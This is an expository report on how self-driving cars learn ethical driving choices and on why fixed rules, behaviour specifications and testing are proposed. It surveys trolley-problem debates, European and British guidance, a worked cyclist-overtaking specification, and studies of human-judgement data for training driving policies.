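# Testing, Fixed Rules and Disclosure Before Self-Driving Cars Use Learned Ethics

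## How a car can learn ethical choices, and why tests and rules are asked for first

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. It detects what is on the road, predicts where other road users will go, plans a path, then steers, brakes and accelerates to follow it. Its maker designs it to drive within an operational design domain, which is a specified set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. Such systems already carry passengers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin early that year.

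Engineers built early self-driving systems from separate modules. One model detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, a third recognised when a light had turned green, and hand-written logic connected them. An end-to-end system uses a single trained model for everything from sensing to choosing the manoeuvre. Tesla builds its cars this way. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), head of the company's AI team, explained that the model takes in video from eight cameras, along with speed, sound and navigation instructions. He put the input at roughly two billion tokens, the small units into which engineers divide a model's input. The model outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking.

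The companies disagree in public about which design is safer. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios pointed out that Waymo has an interest here, because a standard built on years of testing favours the firm with the longest head start. The designs are more alike than this disagreement suggests. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Waymo's current system has three large parts, and during training, errors in the final path are used to correct all three. In both companies' designs, a trained model, called the learned driving policy, turns what the car senses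 into a planned path or action.

### How a driving policy learns

In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and adjust the model until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the driver did. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes an early example, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle called ALVINN that learned to steer after watching a human driver for two minutes. The model can learn to give a cyclist extra room or slow down near a school gate without anyone explaining why the driver did so. Elluswamy sees this as a strength. In a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that a machine trained on human driving picks up values that match those of people. Goodall had earlier pointed out that what people do can differ from what they believe is right. For example,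 a driver may push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a model can copy that too.

Reinforcement learning does not need examples of correct driving. Engineers define a score, and the model tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total reward over time. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) illustrates this long-term view with a tired academic who has a paper to finish. A nap gives sleep at once, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early gives more sleep in total, so it is the better policy. Waymo runs this kind of training in simulation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The model's ethical choices depend on the relative size of the rewards and penalties. If the reward for arriving a minute sooner is larger than the penalty for a near miss with a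 pedestrian, the model will learn to accept near misses.

Preference learning starts from people's judgements of which of two actions is better. For example, judges might watch two ways of overtaking the same cyclist and pick the better one. After many thousands of such comparisons, a model can predict the judges' choices, and engineers can train the driving policy towards the actions the model rates highly. The method suits conduct that people recognise more easily than they can define, but the outcome depends on who the judges were and which pairs the maker showed them.

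Makers combine these methods. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers and now relies mostly on data from its own driverless miles. Someone must first define what counts as poor driving. Waymo's software then flags examples of it, and the company generates better alternatives to use as new training data.

### Small allocations of risk

Elluswamy argues that independent rules cannot work for driving, using an everyday example he calls a "tiny trolley problem". A puddle lies ahead, and the car can drive through it or swing into the oncoming lane. A rule against puddles conflicts with a rule against entering the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the cameras can see.

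Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a similar case to 18 specialists in automated driving. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, on a road whose solid double yellow lines forbid crossing. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in view. The specialists consistently put safety first but disagreed about obeying the law. Several treated traffic rules as a strict moral baseline, while one thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, where rigid obedience would add risk. The same person wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. The study shows that experienced people have no ready-made rule for an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre,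 but a carmaker cannot infer from it what the public would accept, because it covered only 18 people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts.

Each of these choices looks trivial on its own, but a maker sets them for every car it runs, while a human driver makes them case by case. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 cars each overtake 40 cyclists a day, or 14.6 million passes a year. If a wide pass ends in a collision once in ten million times and a tighter one three times in ten million, passing more tightly would raise the expected number of collisions from about 1.5 to 4.4 a year, even though no single pass would look wrong to an observer.

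Choosing a speed past a school involves the same trade-off. Covering 300 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h adds about 14 seconds to the passenger's trip, but if the car hits a child, it does so with only 36 per cent of the energy it would have at 50 km/h. A rolling stop at a seemingly empty junction saves a second or two but slightly increases the risk to anyone the sensors have missed.

In each case, the people in the car usually benefit while people outside it bear the risk. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a study of how cars plan their paths, the risk to other road users generally differs from the risk to the car, so a plan that is safe for the car may still disregard the risk to others. A close pass hardly endangers the people in the car, so a system that weighs only the car's own risk against travel time has little reason to move over.

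### The dispute over the trolley problem

Public debate has concentrated on a much rarer kind of choice. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned the idea into the Moral Machine, an online poll in which millions of people chose whom a car should spare among potential victims who differed in age, sex and other traits. According to the National Academies' *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, some people want to use the pooled answers to program cars.

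Roff thinks trolley cases misdescribe how a self-driving car makes decisions. A trolley case has one decision with certain outcomes, while a car makes a long series of decisions from incomplete sensor readings, and each decision changes the situation it faces next. Training a car on trolley cases would also take hundreds or thousands of repetitions, and someone would have to tell the system the right answer each time. Philosophers have not agreed on that answer, and she thinks more computation cannot supply it.

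Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) raise practical objections in *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, points out that driving instructors already teach a better response, which is to slow down beforehand on a narrow street where a sudden obstacle might be unavoidable. He calls such moments "upstream decision points". Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, says the trolley problem has drawn attention away from how companies decide whether to wait until the car is safer than a human driver or release it earlier in the hope that it improves. Their colleague Marilyn Wolf asks whether anyone yet knows how to build a car that people would want near a school when classes let out, or whether makers should stick to highways for now.

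Crashes will still happen, though, and Goodall's paper explains why better software cannot remove them all. A car waiting at a red light with queued vehicles on every side has nowhere to go when a distracted truck driver comes up behind it. In his main example an oncoming bus drifts into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can veer off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past in the hope that the bus corrects itself, which is unlikely. Goodall writes a primitive version of the calculation as

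$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

Here X stands for a choice of path and its possible outcomes x, P for the probability of each outcome given that choice, and s for how bad the outcome is. Estimating P is an engineering problem, but setting s is a moral one, as an example with made-up harm scores shows. In this example, squeezing past has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and failure causes a harm of 60 to the car's occupants and 50 to the people in the bus.

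| Choice | Expected harm to the car's occupants | Expected harm to people in the bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veer off the bridge | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Try to squeeze past | 54 | 45 | 99 |

A system drives off the bridge if it counts everybody, and hits the bus if it counts only its own occupants. The sensors, probabilities and formula are the same in both cases, and only the weight given to different people changes.

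How often a car could choose whom to hit is open to doubt. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given tyre grip and the limits on what the car can know. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to choose between victims is probably slow enough to avoid the dilemma, and that a faster one lacks the control to carry out its choice. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, grants for the sake of argument that such cases never occur. He argues that they still help isolate what counts morally, just as the ideal gas law is useful for real gases although no gas is ideal. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. Hardly anyone believes that the car must accelerate into the motorcyclist to deflect the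 skid, as it would have to if avoiding harm were all that counted.

Keeling concedes that a car cannot run a procedure that takes in trolley cases and returns permitted actions, partly because such procedures presuppose knowledge the car lacks and partly because learned systems do not follow explicit rules. He still regards trolley cases as a tool for people who are working out which considerations a car should respect. That view is compatible with nearly everything the critics say about how often such cases occur, and the critics have the stronger argument about where a maker should spend its time. Roff's point about training also applies more widely than she recognizes. Somebody has to decide what counts as right before a system can learn to overtake a cyclist, just as somebody has to before it can learn to choose between five people and one.

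### Goodall's three phases

Goodall proposed a sequence for introducing ethics into cars, and it is still a useful template for combining rules with learning.

Phase 1 uses written rules only. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on them in the open, and they cover what most people already accept: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. Where the rules do not separate two options, for instance because both lead to similar injuries, a numerical safety measure breaks the tie. Goodall wants that measure kept apart from insurance costs. A car that minimised expected payouts would aim for the motorcyclist with a helmet over the one without, and so punish people for protecting themselves. Where the rules conflict or run out, the car should brake and evade. (Davnall would strike out the second half of that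 instruction.)

In Phase 2, engineers train a neural network on simulations and on recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real collision. The Phase 1 rules still limit what the car may do, and the network handles situations they don't cover. In 2014 Goodall noted that the software for this did not yet exist.

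Phase 3 requires the system to explain its decisions in ordinary language. He had in mind a method that extracts approximate rules from a trained network and translates them into sentences. He wanted these explanations because investigators who cannot tell why a car behaved as it did cannot make sure that it won't do so again.

He puts the rules first partly because of what engineers could build at the time, and partly because a network trained on too narrow a set of examples can pick up morals that nobody intended. Fixed boundaries limit the damage while it learns, which he compares to parents enforcing limits on a child whose moral sense is still developing. He also worries about commercial pressure. Buyers prefer a car that protects them over strangers, and a maker could hide that preference in a network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it. Published rules make such a preference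 harder to hide.

The industry has not followed Goodall's order exactly. Companies have trained networks on driving in general, ethics included, and some have then built limits around them. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, which resembles Phase 2 with its boundaries in place. But Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based", so part of it may be learned too. Goodall's rules also leave a gap in everyday cases. They rank the outcomes of crashes, and ranking death as worse than injury does not determine how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

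### Why reading the code is not enough

Rolling stops show the difference between written and learned behaviour. Econlife (2022) reports that Tesla programmed cars to roll through stop signs below 5.6 miles an hour when they detected no pedestrians, cyclists or other cars. After federal regulators objected, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and switched the function off with a software update. Engineers could find and delete the behaviour because someone had chosen it and set a threshold for it.

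Now suppose a model learns the same habit from recordings of drivers who roll through stop signs. No line of code contains the habit, because it is spread across the numbers that training has set, and it may appear only at certain junctions or in certain light. Hand-written software can also be hard to read, and Waymo calls the old patchwork of modules "spaghetti". But an inspector can search hand-written code for a rule and ask who wrote it and why.

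This upsets the usual way of making software safe, in which designers write down what each part must do, build it, and test it against what they wrote. Koopman warns that with machine learning the design intent can become implicit in what the model has learned, making it hard for testers to know whether they have run the right tests. His team found that a commonly used vision system, given a little visual noise, failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests through long stretches of video. An examiner who sees a learner driver stop for one pedestrian can assume that the learner would also stop for one in a yellow coat, but nobody can assume this of a model. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), finds a similar problem in the law, because states regulate human drivers and human-driven vehicles separately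 and neither regime suits a system that does the driver's job by a fundamentally different process.

Elluswamy disputes the idea that an end-to-end system is unreadable. He says engineers can attach probes that reconstruct what the network has registered of the scene, and can replay old failures in a simulator. In one case he shows, a car drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and a newer network steers away in a recreation of the same scene. This is good evidence that the fault was repaired, but it was found because a human driver took over. For a car without a human driver, the maker has to look for such faults before release, and needs a written standard for the minimum distance the car must keep from pedestrians.

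The maker first writes a behaviour specification, a testable statement of how the car must act and which requirement takes priority when two conflict. The maker then gathers human judgements, trains a model on them, searches the model for unwanted learned behaviour (regular patterns that break the specification) and removes what it finds. Next it adds guardrails, which are fixed, human-written rules that can block or replace a proposed action, and tests the finished system. It discloses what passengers, the public and regulators need to know, applies for approval, and repeats the tests after every change.

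## Writing down how the car should behave

Suppose a trained model leaves cyclists an average of 1.2 metres when it overtakes them. The human drivers in its training recordings may have left the same gap, in which case the model has learned what the data contained. Without a written minimum, an engineer's view that this is too close is only an opinion. Once the behaviour specification requires at least 1.5 metres, the engineer can count every closer pass as a failure.

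The maker has to write the specification before training because it needs the specification to choose recordings, set penalties and instruct the people who judge examples. A maker that waits to see what the model does will also be tempted to write a standard that the model already meets.

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that nobody can write an explicit rule for every combination of weather, traffic and road users. A specification does not need such rules, because it sets limits on the result, and a learned system can meet those limits in ways its engineers never described. The maker can extend the specification when testing or experience exposes a gap.

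### What the existing guidance settles

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. The rules put human life above property and animals. The best known rule forbids a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex. Under this rule, a maker cannot use the Moral Machine's pooled answers to decide whom a car should spare. A tester can check the ban by changing only the age of a simulated pedestrian and seeing whether the car's path changes.

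The ban covers only unavoidable accidents, so a car may still slow down more for a child on the pavement than for an adult, since children are more likely to run out. A specification should state the ban and this permission separately. Otherwise a tester who finds that the car treats children differently will not know whether that is a fault.

In 2020 an expert group gave the European Commission twenty recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Three of its members also co-wrote the paper by Reed and colleagues, which discusses two of the recommendations in detail. Recommendation 1 is that automated vehicles should reduce, or at least not increase, physical harm to their users and other road users, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. Recommendation 4 is to consider carefully when a car might be allowed to break a traffic rule.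 According to Suryana and colleagues, the group proposed using principles for distributing risk to handle crash dilemmas.

Whether cars meet Recommendation 1 depends on how the maker groups people. In a hypothetical example, human drivers injure 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists, while automated cars injure 60 occupants and 24 cyclists over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 120 to 84, but injuries to cyclists rise by 20 per cent. The cars pass if the maker looks only at the total but fail if it counts cyclists separately, so the specification has to name the groups.

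*Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), the international standard ISO 39003, is a checklist for designers. It covers situations such as lane changes, negotiation with other drivers, giving way to emergency vehicles and unavoidable collisions, but sets no requirements for what the car should decide in any of them. Manufacturers can certify for themselves that they have considered each point. The standard applies only to cars that can drive themselves anywhere, which excludes today's robotaxis because each works only within set conditions, called its operational design domain. The 2022 draft aimed to ensure that cars minimise risk and act in line with "universal expectations of a fair society", but ISO dropped that sentence from the final introduction.

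Its chapter on building rules is more useful for someone drafting a specification. The chapter separates goals, primary rules, supporting rules and exceptions, and lists margins, barriers and buffers as kinds of boundary. In the ordinary sense of these words, "do not cross a solid centre line" would be a primary rule, and permission to cross it for a very slow cyclist would be an exception. A margin would be extra distance beyond the minimum, a barrier would be a limit the car may never cross, and a buffer would be spare time or space to absorb a mistake. Sorting sentences this way helps because an engineer who labels something an exception has to name the rule it departs from.

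### The ten draft British principles

The British government has drafted principles that come closer to describing how a car should drive. Under the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, the transport secretary would have to consider ten of them before authorising a vehicle for the road. In shortened form, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official guide to road use;
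2. maintain control of the vehicle at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits for which they are designed;
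10. take account of the particular territory where they will operate.

Short notes explain each principle, and two of them matter a good deal for learned systems. Under principle 6, a vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The cars in the example above, which injure 20 per cent more cyclists, might pass or fail, because the draft does not define "disproportionate". Under principle 10, data taken from human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A maker that trains on unfiltered data from its customers' driving would struggle to show that the data meets this standard. The department considered a principle on explainability but left it to other parts of the regulatory regime.

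The draft does not rank its principles. If obeying a traffic law (principle 1) would increase the danger to a pedestrian (principles 6 and 7), a maker cannot tell from the list which should take priority. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, the transport technology industry's association, supports the draft as a foundation but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

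Most of the public argument has been about the overall standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for principles that would make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act allows a higher standard, but the government has chosen "equivalent". The phrase "careful and competent" comes from criminal law, and the 2026 UN rules use almost the same wording. As Reed and colleagues explain, a British driver who falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver commits careless driving, and one who falls far below it commits dangerous driving.

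Critics told the department that "careful and competent" is not a high standard even for people, and is unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Its defenders reply that it is well above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The department also argues that a stricter standard would delay the safety benefits of the cars. Industry respondents object that nobody has defined what "higher than careful and competent" means.

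That last objection is weaker than it looks, because a demanding human standard can be defined without changing the phrase. In the workshops behind the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), one participant suggested using the advanced driving exam as the benchmark, and others liked the idea. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working out how to assess automated lane-keeping systems, already defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

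Others want a numerical target. The American group Families for Safe Streets proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average before full-scale commercial deployment, according to *Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes. The Department for Transport decided against one, arguing that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results and that collision figures arrive only after the cars have been allowed onto the road. Koopman would also keep the comparison with a careful and competent driver because such a driver adjusts to the situation, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*.

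The choice between "equivalent" and "higher" matters less for writing a specification than either side suggests. A fleet could be ten times safer than human drivers on average and still pass cyclists too closely. An engineer needs a minimum passing distance in metres, and neither "careful" nor "ten times safer" provides one.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government does not appear to have published its response by early December, so a maker writing a specification now should expect the wording to change.

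### Why "obey every traffic law" is not enough

Reed and colleagues tested whether the law could supply the missing detail, taking speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. They used responses to a 2018 consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The 178 respondents included carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals.

Even a rule that seems as clear as a speed limit doesn't settle how fast a car should drive. Driving at the limit in thick fog may still count as careless driving, because the law also requires "due care" and "reasonable consideration" for others. The statute doesn't specify how much the car should slow down.

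Respondents disagreed about whether a car should ever exceed the speed limit. Those against it argued that any tolerance would become the new limit, and that a car should never begin a manoeuvre that might require speeding. Those in favour said a car might need to speed to finish overtaking when a vehicle is approaching, or to slow gradually for a lower limit instead of braking sharply. Some suggested allowing speeding for at most five or ten seconds. Nobody wanted cars to go markedly faster than the limit. The opponents are right about planning, but a car that pulled out on a clear road may still meet somebody coming the other way at twice the limit, so the specification also has to cover situations that good planning is meant to prevent.

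Driving on a footpath is an offence in Britain, except to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. A car that has to obey this law must judge what counts as an emergency, and there are few court decisions to guide it.

| Reason for mounting the pavement | View of respondents |
|---|---|
| To avoid a collision | A majority would allow it as a last resort |
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | A small majority would allow it at low speed |
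| To let another vehicle through a narrow street | About a third would allow it |

A small majority of respondents would allow the car to mount the kerb for an emergency vehicle. The Highway Code tells drivers to avoid this, so draft principle 1 discourages it. A minority would forbid it in every case because of the danger to children, older people and people who cannot see or hear a car coming. Some respondents proposed conditions that an engineer could test, such as driving at walking pace and only when the pavement is clear of people.

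Police overlook many small breaches by human drivers and never see most of the others, while an automated car records every one of its own. People therefore drive by looser rules than the written ones, and expect other drivers to do the same. In a 2021 study cited by Reed and colleagues, Goodall found that automated cars were rear-ended 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones. He thought the way automated cars stop at junctions probably contributed.

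### Who decides

If the law leaves these choices open and nobody else makes them, the carmaker will. Reed and colleagues object that cars would then behave differently from brand to brand, according to values the public never agreed to. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula written by people that scores each possible action by how well it matches what society wants. The car would take the highest-scoring action. The formula would account for who acts, how the event unfolds and everyone it affects, as well as the outcome.

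In an invented example, the car that could exceed the speed limit to finish overtaking has a collision risk of 4 in 10,000 if it stays within the limit and 1 in 10,000 if it speeds up for four seconds. If the formula treats a brief breach of the law as equivalent to an added collision risk of 2 in 10,000, the car speeds up. If it sets the breach at 5 in 10,000, the car stays within the limit. As with Goodall's harm scores, engineers can estimate the risks but cannot settle how much weight to give to breaking the law.

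Reed and colleagues propose that a UN body design the framework and that national ministries set the values, after public deliberation and trials in simulation. Governments could revise the values as experience accumulated. Carmakers could still compete on comfort or sportiness within those bounds, but owners could not alter the formula. The paper rejects an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob", with which passengers would choose between altruistic, impartial and egoistic driving, because a passenger who chose the egoistic setting might cause a pedestrian's death.

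The same paper argues that a machine cannot learn such a function from human behaviour or feedback. That claim now looks too strong, since engineers routinely train models on people's judgements. But the case for public authority does not depend on it, because even if a model predicted human judgements perfectly, someone would still have to decide whose judgements it should predict.

Citizens also disagree. For *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), Reed, Houghton and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about an urban self-driving bus. They found broad support for several "red lines", such as protecting all road users equally and not taking risks to save time or money. But workshop participants strongly suggested that the bus must always obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents who had to choose between an injury and a broken rule preferred to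 break the rule. A government that relied on the workshops alone would give much more weight to obeying the law than one that relied on the survey. Governments should therefore ask people about concrete cases as well as general principles.

The red line about saving time also needs a number before anyone can apply it. One specialist interviewed by Suryana and colleagues said that a car aiming for zero risk might never move.

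Governments have the best claim to decide conflicts in which one group gains and another bears the risk. Until they do, a carmaker has to choose provisional values, and it should mark them as its own choices so that a regulator can find and overrule them.

### A slow cyclist and a solid line

The case of the cyclist and the solid double line shows how much work this takes. The 18 specialists gave thirteen kinds of reason for how a car should plan its manoeuvres, including legal compliance, fairness, comfort, local custom and emissions. Many expected the car to stay behind the cyclist for legal or safety reasons. The interviewers did not ask what the car ought to do, but some specialists volunteered a view. Only one, an expert in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, even if that meant crossing the line.

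Safety was a reason both for staying behind the cyclist and for passing. Staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre, but a car that follows too closely can distress the cyclist, and a driver stuck in the queue behind may do something rash. Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. The car may favour practical aims such as comfort and efficiency over strict legality if safety is "fully maintained". Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure needs tight constraints. A tester cannot apply these guidelines without knowing what "fully maintained" means in metres and seconds.

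Suppose the same scene takes place on a British road with a 30 mph limit and a solid white line on the car's side. One of the specialists mentioned that British drivers may overtake a slow cyclist. Under the Highway Code, a driver may cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear. Beginning with "protect vulnerable road users", a maker might write the following requirements, in order of priority.

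| Priority | Requirement | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap to the cyclist while passing | At least 1.5 m | Highway Code advice for speeds up to 30 mph |
| 2 | Clear view ahead before pulling out | At least 200 m | Value choice, using the calculation below |
| 3 | Crossing the solid line | Only if the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less | Law |
| 4 | Distance behind the cyclist while waiting | At least 10 m | Value choice |
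| 5 | Speed while passing | At most 20 mph | Value choice (the legal limit is 30 mph) |
| 6 | Longest wait before the car looks for a place to let others by | 60 seconds | Value choice |

The 1.5-metre gap is advice, and a driver who leaves less does not automatically commit an offence. The advice would carry more weight for a self-driving car, because draft principle 1 includes the Highway Code. Leaving that gap also rules out passing a cyclist within the lane. If the lane is 3.3 metres wide, the car is 2 metres wide and the cyclist's outer handlebar is 1.05 metres from the kerb, a car that stays inside the line leaves a gap of only 25 centimetres. To leave 1.5 metres, the car has to go 1.25 metres over the line.

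The clear view the car needs before overtaking a cyclist depends on arithmetic and a judgement about how fast other people drive. Suppose the car is 10 metres behind a cyclist doing 9 mph, accelerates gently to 20 mph and pulls back in when it is 10 metres ahead. With ordinary vehicle lengths and an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, this takes about 7 seconds, and the car covers 54 metres. In that time, an oncoming car covers 94 metres at the 30 mph limit, or 125 metres at 40 mph. A maker that trusts other drivers to obey the limit could add a margin of 20 metres and accept a view of about 170 metres. With the same margin, a maker that allows for a driver at 40 mph needs about 200 metres. The extra 30 metres protects the cyclist if an oncoming driver is speeding, but it gives the car fewer chances to overtake and so lengthens the passenger's journey.

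The order of priority matters when the requirements conflict. If an oncoming car appears from a driveway halfway through the pass, the automated car should brake and drop back behind the cyclist, keeping 1.5 metres of clearance even if it has to stay over the line for another second. A model with a strong penalty for crossing lines might instead cut in early, across the cyclist's path.

The wait needs the most careful wording, because a model that can avoid a penalty for delay by accepting a smaller gap or a shorter view may learn to accept less the longer it waits. Here, the only change after 60 seconds is that the car starts looking for a safe place to pull in and let the queue go by. The fixed rules around the learned system can later check the gap and the view while the car is driving.

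The choice is hardest when the cyclist is doing 12 mph and the road is visibly empty for 400 metres. The law forbids crossing the line, but the specialists who favoured overtaking would probably cross it. If the line continues for another 600 metres, staying behind the cyclist delays the passenger by about 67 seconds compared with driving at the limit. A maker could write an exception for cyclists up to 15 mph, but its whole fleet would then break the law as a matter of policy to save a passenger about a minute. A maker that thinks the 10 mph threshold is too low should ask the government to raise it, and keep its cars behind the cyclist until the law changes.

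## Collecting examples of human judgement

A minimum gap of 1.5 metres limits how closely a car may pass a cyclist, but it does not settle how early the car should slow down for a cyclist who looks unsteady, or whether it should let a waiting van out of a side street. For such choices, a maker can collect examples of human judgement and train the learned driving policy on them. The main kinds of example record different things.

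| Data | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | What people do in traffic | Whether anyone approves of it |
| Survey answers about a driver's conduct | What people approve of in somebody else | The speed, distance or path a car should choose |
| Choices between victims | Whom people would spare in a certain crash | Probabilities, degrees of harm and ordinary driving |
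| Written principles given to a language model | How the model applies somebody's wording | Whether the people affected accept the result |

Pairwise judgements, the raw material of preference learning, measure which of two actions people prefer but not whether either is acceptable.

### Recorded driving

Recordings of human driving are plentiful and contain the actual speeds and distances that a car needs, but they mix good driving with bad. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two for the chip company Nvidia. They started with a public collection of more than 300,000 driving clips, each 20 seconds long. A program scored the human drivers on fixed rules such as keeping to the lane and making progress. The researchers then picked out stretches where the drivers scored badly and asked people whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances.

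Annotators judged 33,577 two-second windows and marked 15.3 per cent of them as failures. In the rest, the driver had scored badly for an acceptable reason, such as moving over to get round an obstacle. A model that imitated all these recordings would also learn the roughly 5,100 failures. The researchers looked only at driving that the program had already marked down, so a close pass that it scored well would never have reached an annotator. The 15.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often people drive badly.

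*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained driver's path with an alternative. The paper's main author, who judged all 1,166 pairs, preferred the driver's path in 91.7 per cent of the 663 pairs where the choice was between staying in lane and making progress. The figure fell to 60.4 per cent for the 503 pairs where the alternative simply made more progress. Copying the human is therefore a much better guide to some choices than to others, though the percentages reflect one expert's opinion.

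### What 274 philosophers thought of a yellow light

A survey can ask people directly what they approve of. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) used one in *Morality on the road* to test the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. According to this model, people judge conduct by weighing the character and intentions of the person acting (the agent), whether the act follows the rules (the deed) and how things turn out (the consequence).

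The researchers recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, through a mailing list and through philosophy departments in the United States and Canada. Of the 390 who began the survey, 306 finished it. The researchers dropped 32 who gave the same answer to every item on a scale, which left 274.

Each participant read two short stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and reaches a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. In the other, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to the vet, and either obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign. Each story had eight versions, covering every combination of good and bad agent, deed and consequence, and participants saw one version of each at random. They rated how acceptable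 the driver's conduct was to them personally and to society, from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the two ratings because they were closely correlated.

All three factors affected the ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each one accounts for. By the usual convention 1 per cent is a small effect, 6 per cent a medium one and 14 per cent a large one. (The paper does not state the difference in points for the agent, but its test statistics imply about 2.1.)

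| Factor | Good version rated higher by | Share of variation, both stories | Share of variation, yellow-light story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2.1 points | 5.1% | 15% |
| Deed | 2.7 points | 9.8% | 12% |
| Consequence | 1.1 points | 3.8% | 4% |

The factors also interacted. Obeying the rule added 3.2 points for a driver of good character and 1.8 for one of bad character. A good outcome added 2.1 and 0.8 points, respectively.

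The interaction between the agent and the story accounted for 13.2 per cent of the variation, more than any other interaction or any single factor across both stories. The researchers had written two stories to show that the pattern held in different situations, but their model explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings of the cat story, no better than chance, compared with 49 per cent for the yellow-light story. They reran the analysis on the yellow-light story alone, so the clearest results come from only one situation.

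They had also expected philosophers of different schools to weigh the factors differently. An 11-item questionnaire sorted the participants into 159 who leaned towards virtue ethics, which stresses character, 78 utilitarians, who stress consequences, and 37 deontologists, who stress duties and rules. The researchers detected no difference between the schools in the weight given to any factor.

### Whether such ratings can train a car

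NC State's press release, *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, draws a broad conclusion from that last result. Veljko Dubljević, the study's corresponding author, says that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions", that the findings can therefore be generalised, and that the technique has "tremendous potential for AI training".

Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially in groups this small. The 37 deontologists were spread over eight versions of a story, an average of between four and five readers per version. The groups were also hard to tell apart, since the virtue ethicists agreed more strongly with the questionnaire's items about duties and rules (5.47 out of 7) than the deontologists did (5.15).

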